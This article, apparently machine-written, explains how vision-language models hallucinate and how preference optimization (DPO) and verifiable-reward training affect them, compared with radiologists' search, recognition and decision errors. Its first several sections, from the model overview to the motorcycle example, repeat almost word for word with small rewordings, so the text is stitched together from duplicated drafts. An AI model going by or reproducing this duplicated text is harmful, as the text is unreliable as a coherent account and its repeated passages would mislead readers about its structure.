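# Which stages of a multimodal model's failures can preference optimization correct?

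## How a vision-language model answers a question and how preferences train it

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and a piece of text and writes text in reply. Give one a photograph of a street junction where the traffic light is red, ask what color the light is, and it may answer "green". There are at least three ways this can happen. The model may have drawn its answer from other parts of the picture, such as the cars moving through the junction, and taken almost nothing from the few pixels that show the light. It may have drawn on the right pixels, but without their color surviving anywhere in its internal representation of the image. Or the color was there, in a form that a suitable test could pick up, and the model wrote "green" all the same. (Radiologists sort their own misses along similar lines, into search, recognition and decision errors.)

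Developers now commonly train these models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Which of the three failures can this training correct? One hypothesis is that it mainly changes which answer the model selects and does not change how the model perceives the image.

A hallucination is a statement in the model's answer that the image does not support, so the answer "green" is one whatever its cause. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives two real cases from LLaVA, a widely studied open model. Asked to describe a picture of farmland, LLaVA called a sign that bans motor vehicles a no-parking sign. Asked whether there was a car on an empty road, it answered yes. The paper attributes the first error to a poor fit between the model's visual and language parts, and the second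 to the language part alone, since cars and roads often occur together in text. Both explanations are plausible, but the wrong answers don't establish them; a model that failed to pick up the empty road at all would also have said yes. Leaving something out is a different fault, so a description of the junction that never mentions the traffic light contains no hallucination.

### From the image to the next word

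Most vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder, a small network called the projector, and a language model. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, the encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a vector (a list of 1,280 numbers), according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). The vectors then pass through 32 layers that combine information across patches, so each vector also carries some information about its patch's surroundings. The projector converts each group of four neighboring patch vectors into a single vector, called a visual token, of the length that the language model uses for words (3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version). A photograph of 1,120 by 840 pixels makes 4,800 patches and 1,200 visual tokens. Each token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels, which could easily contain a distant traffic light.

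The language model receives the visual tokens and the tokens of the question (words or pieces of words) as one sequence. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, put the whole arrangement into one formula. With $m$ for the image, $q$ for the question and $y$ for the answer, it reads

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid m, q) = f\big(y \mid [P(E(m));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)]\big)$$

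where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the projector, $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ the vectors for the question's tokens, the square brackets join the two sequences, and $f$ is the language model. The left side is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$, and $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable numbers, the parameters.

Inside the language model the sequence passes through another stack of layers (28 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL), and information moves between positions by attention. At each layer the model computes three vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at position $i$ against the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the scores $s_{ij}$ into weights that add up to 1:

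$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

It then mixes the value vectors in those proportions, transforms the result, and adds it to the vector at position $i$. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. Suppose the model is about to write the color word, and one head puts a weight of 0.3 on the visual token that contains the light. Then that token's value vector makes up three tenths of the mix in that head. We can't tell from this weight whether the value vector carried the color or whether later layers used it.

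An example from Wu and colleagues shows why this matters. The photograph shows a parked motorcycle with nobody on it, and the question is about the gender of the rider. LLaVA-1.5 answered that the rider was a woman, and while it was producing the word "woman" its attention fell on particular image patches and on the word "gender" in the question. So strong attention to the image can accompany an answer with no basis in it. (It's one hand-picked example, and I would not build more on it than that.)

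## How a vision-language model answers a question and how preferences train it

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and a piece of text and writes text in reply. Give one a photograph of a street junction where the traffic light is red, ask what color the light is, and it may answer "green". There are at least three ways this can happen. The model may have drawn its answer from other parts of the picture, such as the cars moving through the junction, and taken almost nothing from the few pixels that show the light. It may have drawn on the right pixels, but without their color surviving anywhere in its internal representation of the image. Or the color was there, in a form that a suitable test could pick up, and the model wrote "green" all the same. (Radiologists sort their own misses along similar lines, into search, recognition and decision errors.)

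Developers commonly train these models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. This training may not correct all three failures. One hypothesis is that it mainly changes which answer the model selects and leaves its perception of the image unchanged.

Whatever its cause, the answer "green" is a hallucination, meaning a statement in the answer that the image does not support. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, give two examples from LLaVA, a widely studied open model. LLaVA described a picture of farmland as having a no-parking sign, when the sign actually bans motor vehicles. It also answered yes when asked whether there was a car on an empty road. Wu and colleagues attribute the first error to a poor fit between the model's visual and language parts, and the second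 to the language part, since cars and roads so often occur together in text. Both explanations are plausible, but the wrong answers don't establish them. A model that failed to detect the empty road at all might also have said yes. Omission is a different fault, so a description of the junction doesn't contain a hallucination just because it never mentions the traffic light.

### From the image to the next word

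Most vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder, a small network called the projector, and a language model. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, the encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, a list of 1,280 numbers (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The patch vectors then pass through 32 layers in which they exchange information, so each one also comes to contain some information about its patch's surroundings. The projector converts every four neighboring patch vectors into a single vector, called a visual token, of the length that the language model uses for words (3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version). A photograph of 1,120 by 840 pixels makes 4,800 patches and 1,200 visual tokens, each covering a square of 28 by 28 pixels, which could easily contain a distant traffic light.

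The language model receives the visual tokens and the tokens of the question (words or pieces of words) as one sequence. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, put the whole arrangement into one formula. With $m$ for the image, $q$ for the question and $y$ for the answer, it reads

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid m, q) = f\big(y \mid [P(E(m));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)]\big)$$

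where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the projector, $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ the vectors for the question's tokens, and $f$ the language model; the square brackets join the two sequences. The left side is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, the parameters.

Inside the language model the sequence passes through another stack of layers (28 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL), and information moves between positions by attention. At each layer the model computes three vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at position $i$ against the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the scores $s_{ij}$ into weights that add up to 1:

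$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

It then mixes the value vectors in those proportions and adds the result, after a further transformation, to the vector at position $i$. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. Suppose the model is about to write the color word, and one head puts a weight of 0.3 on the visual token that contains the light. Then that token's value vector makes up three tenths of that head's mix. We can't tell from the weight alone whether the value vector carried the color or whether later layers used it.

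In an example from Wu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 was asked the gender of the rider in a photograph of a parked motorcycle with nobody on it. It answered that the rider was a woman, and while producing the word "woman" it attended to particular image patches as well as to the word "gender" in the question. This single example shows that a model can attend to the image and still give an answer that has no basis in it.

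After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has about 152,000 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL. It selects one, appends it to the sequence and runs again to choose the next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In a made-up example, the model might give "green" a probability of 0.5 and "red" 0.4 after "The traffic light is", so a small shift in these probabilities could change the answer.

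The model could produce the 0.4 without detecting any red in the image, because a language model can learn from text that traffic lights are usually red or green. Lee and colleagues measured how well a model can answer questions about images from text alone. They connected an encoder to GLM-5.2, a language model with no vision of its own, and tested it on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions about images. It scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, compared with 12.2% for random guessing.

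Some recent models depart from the standard design. In Qwen3-VL, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL, features from three depths of the encoder also enter the first three layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). These features use the same grid as the ordinary visual tokens (*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, 2026), so they add other levels of description but no extra resolution. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 models cap the number of visual tokens per image at 70 to 1,120, depending on the setting. The 12-billion-parameter version has no vision encoder and instead converts patches of 48 by 48 pixels directly with a single matrix multiplication, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Locating a failure "in the encoder" therefore requires first checking that the model has one and that its output enters the language model in only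 one place.

### From good answers to preferred answers

After a long first phase of training on images and text, developers usually turn to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect images and questions with good answers, and adjust the parameters to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid m, q)$$

which amounts to making each token of the given answer more probable. For the junction photograph the given answer would be "The traffic light is red." The word "green" loses ground only because probabilities have to add up to 1. The training data contain no sign that "green" in particular was the mistake to avoid.

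Preference optimization supplies that sign. For the same photograph $m$ and question $q$, "What color is the traffic light?", the preferred answer $y_w$ is "The traffic light is red" and the rejected answer $y_l$ is "The traffic light is green." (The subscripts stand for "win" and "lose".) Real pairs can differ just as narrowly. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a pair in which a window has curtains in both answers, but they are floral in one and white in the other.

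Preference pairs can be made in several ways. In the original method, the model writes two answers and a person picks the better one. For one of their datasets, Wu and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 write both answers and a second model rank them. For another, they gave a model doctored images and questions and used its faulty answers as the rejected ones.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced what is now the commonest way to train on such pairs, known as DPO. They wrote it for text. With the image added, as in Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, the loss for one pair is

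$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l\big), \qquad \hat r_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid m, q)}$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a fixed copy of the SFT model from which training starts. The letter $i$ stands for $w$ or $l$, and the fraction measures how much more or less probable that answer has become since training started. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. With a large $\beta$, a small departure from the reference is enough to make the loss small. Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, and Wu and colleagues set it to 0.5.

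The DPO loss is derived from an older procedure, in which developers first train a separate reward model that gives each answer a score $r$, and then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to the second step, in which the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$. Solving for the score gives $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the image and the question. The standard Bradley–Terry model of choice assumes that a judge prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$. The extra term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the subtraction, leaving the DPO loss, which doesn't require a separate reward model.

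At the start of training both fractions equal 1, the bracket is 0, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Say that training then doubles the probability of the "red" answer and halves that of the "green" one. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops to about 0.63. The direction of a single step follows from the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, q)\big]$$

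In words, a step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. In the traffic-light pair the opening words "The traffic light is" are common to both answers and cancel exactly, so the push begins at the choice between "red" and "green".

But the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. If "red" falls to half its original probability and "green" falls to a quarter, the loss still decreases, and the lost probability goes to other answers. Wang and colleagues found that the preferred answer often becomes less likely during DPO, and added a term to their own method to prevent it. The loss also has no term for how the model arrived at its answer, and the argument about perception will start from there.

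### Training on answers that a program can check

In a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers during training and a program checks each one against the known correct answer, so the method needs no preference pairs. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models. *Tulu 3* used the method as a separate stage after DPO, with a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

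Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-RFT++*, apply it to images. For naming a species the reward depends on whether the name matches; for locating an object it depends on how well the model's box overlaps the true one. There is also a reward for following the required format, so not every gain in reward is a gain in accuracy. Their training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and grades each against the group:

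$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model answers the traffic-light question eight times, giving two "red" answers with reward 1 and six "green" answers with reward 0. The "red" answers get an $A$ of about 1.7 and the "green" ones about −0.6, so training makes "red" more likely. If all eight answers are "green", the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from them. For this reason, the Qwen team discards image questions on which all 16 sampled answers are wrong when it prepares this kind of training for Qwen3-VL. A preference pair doesn't require the model to produce a right answer, since somebody else can write the preferred one. However, a judge may prefer an answer for its tone or length, whereas a check for "red" tests only whether the answer is "red".

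*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, and *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) make the same distinction between preferences and programmatic checks, but the field's terminology is less consistent. Song and colleagues use "RL" in their title, but their main comparison tests DPO, so their results are evidence about preference optimization. Liu and colleagues report that their method raised accuracy by 24.3 percentage points on fine-grained classification with one example per class, while SFT lowered it by 4.3. This is a large gain on a visual task, but it isn't direct evidence about DPO. Qwen3-VL is a mixed case because one stage of its training uses answers that rules or code can verify, while another combines rules with scores from a judge model, partly to match human preferences. An improvement in the finished model therefore can't be credited to either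 stage alone.

### Which parts the training can change

Developers can freeze part of a model, leaving its parameters fixed while they train the rest. The Qwen team first trained only the projector of Qwen3-VL, then unfroze the rest of the model. For Qwen2.5-VL, the team froze the vision encoder during both SFT and DPO. Song and colleagues instead updated every parameter, including the encoder's, in both their SFT and DPO runs.

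A cheaper option is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Take a weight matrix $W$ in the language model with 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns, nearly 13 million numbers. Instead of changing $W$, the developer freezes it and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

$B$ has 3,584 rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and 3,584 columns, and $\alpha$ scales the result. At rank $r = 64$, used in the DPO runs of Wang and colleagues, the correction has about 459,000 adjustable numbers, under 4% of the original. At rank 4, used in *What to Edit Next* (2026) to fine-tune a Qwen3-VL model to suggest image edits, it has under 29,000. A small rank restricts the kinds of change possible, but a low-rank change can still have a large effect on the output. Adapter placement also matters. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning against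 hallucination, the adapters are only on the language side and the encoder stays frozen.

If the encoder is frozen, the junction photograph produces the same patch vectors before and after training. If those vectors don't contain the color of the light, training the rest of the model can't recover it, although the model could still learn to guess better. Training other parts can still improve performance on visual tasks. Lee and colleagues froze both the encoder and GLM-5.2 and trained only the projector between them, on 1,000 examples of matching a point in one image to the same point in another. Accuracy on the corresponding task in BLINK, a benchmark of visual skills, rose from 26.2% to 56.4%. This was a single run, and the training wasn't DPO. But because the encoder hadn't changed, the most natural reading is that its vectors already contained the useful information and the projector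 had not been passing it on in a usable form.

Whether the encoder is frozen affects how much a before-and-after comparison can prove. Freezing the encoder during DPO guarantees that its representation stays the same, so the comparison can't show how DPO would change a trainable encoder. Testing that requires runs like those of Song and colleagues.

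## Search, recognition and decision errors in radiology

Radiologists overlook up to 30% of small abnormalities on chest X-rays, although they can see them once someone points them out, according to *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* (Carmody, Nodine and Kundel, 1981). Researchers first divided misses into search, recognition and decision errors to try to explain this. Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody (1978) recorded where radiologists looked while searching chest films for lung nodules, small round spots that can be an early sign of cancer. They then sorted the nodules the radiologists had missed.

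The eyes don't sweep smoothly over an image. They jump from point to point and pause at each for a fraction of a second, and vision is sharpest around the point where they pause. Each pause is a fixation. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, describe how the researchers turned fixations into a sorting rule. If a radiologist never fixated within 2.8 degrees of a missed nodule, the miss was a search error. If the radiologist did, but for less than 600 milliseconds, it was a recognition error. Anything longer was a decision error. (The degrees measure an angle at the eye. On a film 70 cm away, 2.8 degrees is about 3.4 cm.)

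A radiologist may miss a nodule half hidden by a rib because their gaze stays on the other lung and they never examine it. If their gaze lands on the nodule for 300 milliseconds and moves on, they presumably took it for part of the rib. If it stays for two seconds, they presumably noticed something odd and then decided it was harmless. These explanations are inferred from timing alone, and the one about the two-second look has drawn most of the criticism.

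By this rule, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. So the radiologist had looked at the nodule in roughly seven misses out of ten. The experiment may have been very small, since 20 misses divided six, five and nine would give exactly these shares. If so, reclassifying two misses would change a share by ten percentage points. But Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, report similar proportions in a variety of studies. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes the traditional view that the three types of error are about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung. Even then, readers would have looked at about two thirds of what they missed.

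Some evidence also suggests that readers register something about the nodules they go on to miss. Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel (1993), in *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images*, summarize earlier gaze recordings in which readers had looked for a prolonged time at about 65% of the tumors they missed. Readers looked at regions with a missed tumor for 2.44 seconds on average, compared with 0.51 seconds for tumor-free regions and 2.76 seconds for tumors they reported. If they had registered nothing about the missed tumors, they should have looked at them for about as long as they looked at tumor-free regions.

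Carmody and colleagues had four radiologists each search ten chest images six times. Six of the images had a nodule. They counted "comparative scans", in which the eyes fixate the nodule, jump at least 5 degrees away and come back. The radiologists made such scans for 86% of the nodules they fixated but didn't report, 83% of those they reported with low confidence and only 19% of those they reported with high confidence. On normal images, the same movement occurred 59 times in 94 viewings, counting every location. Carmody and colleagues take the scans of unreported nodules as a sign that the radiologists recognized a possible abnormality and decided against reporting it. The radiologists saw the same six nodules repeatedly, so the percentages may not generalize, but they clearly didn't treat these spots as empty lung.

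### How the mix of errors changes with the task

A chest CT scan is a stack of cross-sectional images that the radiologist scrolls through. Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, point out that the stack can run to 1,000 images and that a nodule of 4 to 10 mm takes up 0.01% or less of the volume. A radiologist can easily scroll past such a nodule without looking at it. But ribs and blood vessels don't overlap on a CT slice as they do on an X-ray, so the nodule is less ambiguous once the radiologist looks at it. We would therefore expect more search errors and fewer decision errors on CT than on X-rays, and the limited evidence suggests this.

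Trafton Drew and colleagues (2013) tracked the eyes of 24 radiologists reading chest CT and found two search styles. "Drillers" keep their eyes on one region of the lung while they scroll quickly through the stack, then move to another. "Scanners" look over a whole slice before moving slowly to the next. Van De Luecht and Reed (2021), in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*, put search errors at 60% for scanners and 30% for drillers. The drillers also read about 45 chest CT cases a week and the scanners about 20, so practice could account for some of the difference. In a later comparison on abdominal and pelvic CT, which Williams and Drew cite, drillers were no more accurate than scanners.

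Another CT experiment, by Geoffrey Rubin and colleagues (2015), lets us separate the stages for individual readers. Thirteen radiologists searched scans containing 157 nodules. According to Diagnostic Imaging, they covered only 26.7% of the lung on average, and 990 of their 992 correct detections lay within 50 pixels of a point where they had looked. One radiologist looked near 100 of the nodules and reported 47 of those, while another looked near 124 and reported 103. The first therefore missed 110 nodules, 57 outside the searched area and 53 inside it. The second missed about 54, with 33 outside and 21 inside. Search accounted for over half of each reader's misses, well above the 1978 figure of 30%. But most of the difference between the two readers came from nodules they had looked near and not reported.

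Search errors can also be very rare. In fly-through colonography, software moves the viewer along the inside of a reconstructed colon. Williams and Drew report a study of this task with almost no search errors and a majority of recognition errors, presumably because the viewer has less freedom to skip parts of the image. In a study of breast tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of X-ray slices through the breast, missed microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium) were split evenly between search and recognition errors, while missed masses were mainly recognition errors. Microcalcifications are smaller than masses and harder to see from the corner of the eye, so a reader who doesn't look directly at one will probably miss it.

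When an image contains two abnormalities, finding one makes readers less likely to report the other. Radiologists named this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that the first finding satisfies readers and they stop looking. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) review the tests of that theory in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*. In one experiment, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one, which is hard to reconcile with stopping early. In another, they spent less time when there were several, but they reached the 30-second limit on more than 80% of trials, so it isn't clear what they would have done with more time.

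The mix of errors behind these second misses varies a good deal. Wu and Wolfe cite a chest X-ray study with very few search errors, 35% recognition errors and 58% decision errors. In some abdominal examinations, most misses occurred because readers didn't look in the right place. In a laboratory version, where people without medical training looked for faint letter Ts among Ls, search errors were the largest group, at 37.8%. Another 24.3% were classed as "resource depletion", a new category for cases in which the first target seemed to tie up the working memory needed to find the next. Recognition and decision errors together made up only 20%. Adamo and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because the letters appear at random places, while radiologists know where in an image abnormalities are likely to be.

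A radiologist can also look straight at something and fail to register it because it isn't what they are looking for. Drew and colleagues inserted a picture of a gorilla into five slices of the last lung CT scan in their experiment, and 20 of the 24 radiologists didn't notice it. Wu and Wolfe report that their eyes had rested on it for 329 milliseconds on average, and class most of these misses as recognition errors. That seems right, because a radiologist who had recognized the gorilla probably wouldn't have judged it to be normal tissue. But a gorilla isn't a real medical finding, so the experiment can't establish how often radiologists miss real, unexpected findings in this way.

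### What dwell time can establish

Researchers have never agreed on the gaze time that separates recognition errors from decision errors. The 1978 study used 600 milliseconds, later studies often used 1,000, and Wolfe gives about half a second. A missed nodule that the reader looked at for 800 milliseconds therefore counts as a decision error in some studies and a recognition error in others. Adamo and colleagues object to any single cutoff because different abnormalities take different amounts of time to recognize.

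Williams and Drew report that experts spend less time on nodules in chest X-rays than trainees do and, by the dwell-time rule, make more recognition errors relative to decision errors. Experts are probably doing the same processing faster, not recognizing nodules less well, so the fixed cutoff counts some of their decision errors as recognition errors.

Cain, Adamo and Mitroff tried to get the cutoff from the data instead. They recorded eye movements over thousands of trials of a laboratory search task with multiple targets, and arrived at a value about a quarter of the usual one. More awkwardly for the scheme, Williams and Drew report, there was little evidence of a qualitative difference between the errors on either side of it. A model in which evidence builds up gradually described the data better. In the simplest version, the evidence after $t$ seconds of looking is

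$$x(t) = vt + \text{noise}$$

and the observer recognizes the target when $x$ reaches a threshold $a$, which takes $a/v$ seconds on average. The rate $v$ is higher for a conspicuous target. With made-up numbers, a conspicuous nodule might need 0.4 seconds and a faint one a full second. A reader who leaves the faint nodule after 0.7 seconds hasn't gathered enough evidence to recognize it, but the 600-millisecond rule would make this a decision error.

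Looking longer doesn't always add evidence, though. Carmody and colleagues directed three observers' gaze to the spot in question, then flashed chest images for between 60 and 480 milliseconds. Nodule identification improved up to 180 milliseconds and then leveled off at 84%. For the least visible nodules, it was only 53% even at 480 milliseconds. Carmody and colleagues conclude that the observers needed to compare the area around the nodule with normal structures elsewhere in the image, such as rib endings and blood vessels. This fits the comparative scans, but it also means a reader can stare at a nodule for a long time and still lack the information needed to recognize it.

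A long gaze doesn't prove that the reader identified the nodule and consciously rejected it. Brunyé and colleagues note that readers also fixate for a long time when they struggle to work out what a feature is. In one chest X-ray study, readers looked longer at places where they wrongly reported a nodule than at nodules they reported correctly. Asking readers what they are thinking is a better test. In an overview of eye tracking in radiology, Krupinski and Borah describe an experiment in which 20 observers read 58 chest X-rays, with and without an added nodule, while saying aloud what they were attending to. On this evidence, failures of recognition caused more of the satisfaction-of-search misses than faulty decisions did. Adamo and colleagues add that the share of decision errors was lower than a single dwell-time cutoff would have given.

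Talking aloud also reduced the satisfaction-of-search misses, perhaps because the observers searched more deliberately, so the method changed some of the behavior it was supposed to measure. Still, some of the 45% in the original study were probably really recognition errors, though we can't tell how many from dwell times alone.

The distinction between looking and not looking is clearer, as Rubin's 990 detections out of 992 suggest, but peripheral vision blurs it somewhat. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment with 300-millisecond flashes in which detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from the point of fixation. A reader may therefore have taken in something about a nodule that the 2.8-degree rule counts as never examined. On CT, the search category also combines two faults. A reader may never open the slice containing the nodule, or may open it and look elsewhere. Williams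 and Drew think these probably have different causes.

The scheme also classifies only misses and leaves out false alarms, so a radiologist who marked every shadow on every film would make no decision errors. According to Adamo and colleagues, readers shown one abnormality in some satisfaction-of-search studies made fewer correct reports of the other and also fewer false reports. That looks like reluctance to report rather than poorer vision. The expected rarity of a target can also affect this reluctance. The shares of the three errors don't separate reluctance from poorer vision, so a remedy that reduces "decision errors" may only have made readers more willing to report.

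### Remedies for human readers

If readers look for a long time at many of the nodules they miss, a record of their gaze should help to find those nodules. Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski (1990) tested this. In the design that Krupinski and Borah describe, six radiology residents viewed 40 chest images, half of them with nodules, for 15 seconds each and marked any nodules they found. They then looked again, in one session with circles around every location where their gaze had rested for more than 1,000 milliseconds in total, and in the other without circles. Performance rose by 16% with the circles and didn't change without them.

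Krupinski and colleagues report that correct detections rose by 20% and false positives fell by 27%, compared with a second look without circles. If the residents had only become more willing to report nodules, they would have made more false positives, so they had become better at telling nodules from background. In a 1998 article, Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel report an overall gain of 20% for gaze feedback over a plain second look.

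This kind of feedback can't correct search errors directly, because it doesn't circle nodules the observer never looked at. It targets nodules that the observer looked at for a long time but missed, which count as decision errors under the 1978 rule. But the gaze data may not have been the important part of the feedback. In a replication, the researchers circled places likely to contain tumors without using any gaze data, and performance rose by 21%.

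Krupinski and colleagues then tested why circles help. They used 40 chest images, 20 of them with a simulated tumor so faint that readers would normally detect it less than half the time. In the circled version, every image had a circle, with or without a tumor inside, so the circle didn't give away the answer. They measured performance as the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen tumor image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen tumor-free one (0.5 is guessing).

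Five residents scored 0.502 when they searched freely for 15 seconds. They scored 0.608 when two short lines marked where to look before the image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and 0.767 when the image also had a circle on it. In a second experiment, four other residents did about as well in 200 milliseconds as in 2,000 (0.628 and 0.660, not a significant difference), while the circle again made a large difference.

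Telling the residents where to look should have eliminated most search errors, yet they did only a little better than guessing. Ten times as much viewing time didn't help much either. Drawing a circle around the tumor did help, and Krupinski and colleagues think this is because it separates the tumor from distracting anatomy. If a long look followed by a miss were simply a bad judgment of clearly seen evidence, the circle shouldn't have mattered so much. Krupinski and colleagues conclude that features of the tumor drew the readers' gaze, but the readers failed to recognize them as part of a tumor. More conspicuous nodules might give a different result.

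Gaze feedback has been less successful in other studies. Wu and Wolfe cite two from 2017, by Drew and Williams and by Peltier and Becker, in which feedback about eye movements did not improve visual search. Part of the difference may be that telling people where they have looked is less specific than singling out their longest looks for reconsideration. A more promising variant uses gaze to adjust computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious places on an image. *New approaches to the analysis of eye movement behaviour across expertise* cites a test in which such a system reduced radiologists' errors more than the conventional version did, but the test used only 20 mammograms.

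Attempts to reduce search errors by making people search more thoroughly have mostly been disappointing. Van Geel and colleagues (2017) taught final-year medical students to view chest X-rays in a fixed order. The students became more systematic, but they didn't cover more of the image or find more abnormalities. Van De Luecht and Reed report no significant difference from non-systematic training in either sensitivity (the share of abnormal cases detected, P = 0.30) or specificity (the share of normal cases correctly passed, P = 0.73).

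In an earlier experiment, Carmody and colleagues had radiologists view chest films in six separate sections to ensure that they looked everywhere. The radiologists found no more nodules than when they saw the whole film, and they made 37% more false positives. One radiologist got around the restriction by switching back and forth between two sections before deciding, and that radiologist's false-positive rate was the same in both conditions. The sections were meant to improve search but made the later stages worse, probably because they prevented the comparisons with normal anatomy that readers rely on.

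More targeted guidance can work. Brunyé and colleagues describe an experiment in which novice radiographers watched a recording of someone else's eye movements before interpreting a chest X-ray. The novices became better at locating nodules, whether the recording came from an expert or another novice, as long as that person had found the nodule. Watching such a recording is not far from being told where the nodule is. Brunyé and colleagues say it remains unclear whether people who learn this way do better on cases that differ from the ones they have watched.

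Recognition errors call instead for practice at telling abnormal from normal on many labeled examples. Van De Luecht and Reed recommend focusing training on recognizing abnormalities, especially in the places where malignant nodules tend to develop. They infer this from the weak results for systematic viewing and from how experts behave, not from a trial of perceptual training.

Comparisons between readers give some indirect support. Krupinski and Borah describe a study in which three staff mammographers detected 89% of the lesions with a false-positive rate of 13%, while three residents detected 72% with a false-positive rate of 53%. The staff mammographers did better on both measures, so the groups didn't differ only in their willingness to report lesions. But experience brings more than labeled examples, and the study had only six readers.

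Computer-aided detection should help with search errors, since a mark can draw attention to a nodule the reader never looked at, but the reader still has to decide whether to believe the mark. A Dutch team found that readers of chest X-rays accepted false marks and dismissed correct ones, especially for subtle nodules, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Short-term feedback fails to increase chest CAD effectiveness* (2012). When readers dismissed a correct mark, what would have been a search error became a recognition or decision error. Adamo and colleagues report that one study of satisfaction of search found no difference between images with and without computer marks, though they also cite a conflicting result.

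### Feedback that gives only right or wrong

Most of the remedies that worked gave readers some information about location. If a radiologist learns only whether each reading was right or wrong, can that feedback correct misses of nodules the radiologist never saw? Preference training raises the same question, because a pair of preferred and rejected answers doesn't usually mark the part of the image that makes one answer better.

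Telling a radiologist "wrong" is useful if they examined a doubtful spot and dismissed it, because there was one obvious candidate for the error and they can treat similar spots with more suspicion next time. If they never looked at the nodule, "wrong" could refer to any part of the lung they passed over, or to a spot they did examine.

Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else might have looked. A radiologist who hears that one of their own readings was wrong therefore can't reliably tell from memory whether it was a search error or a decision error.

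The radiologist can search for longer or report more doubtful spots. Reporting more spots would recover some of the nodules that they had examined and dismissed, but it would also produce more false positives and would not recover nodules outside the area they had looked at. Searching for longer might help. In Rubin's experiment, readers who covered more of the lung tended to detect more nodules, though the correlation was moderate. However, the results for fixed viewing orders and divided films suggest that encouraging radiologists to be more thorough in general is not a reliable way to detect more nodules.

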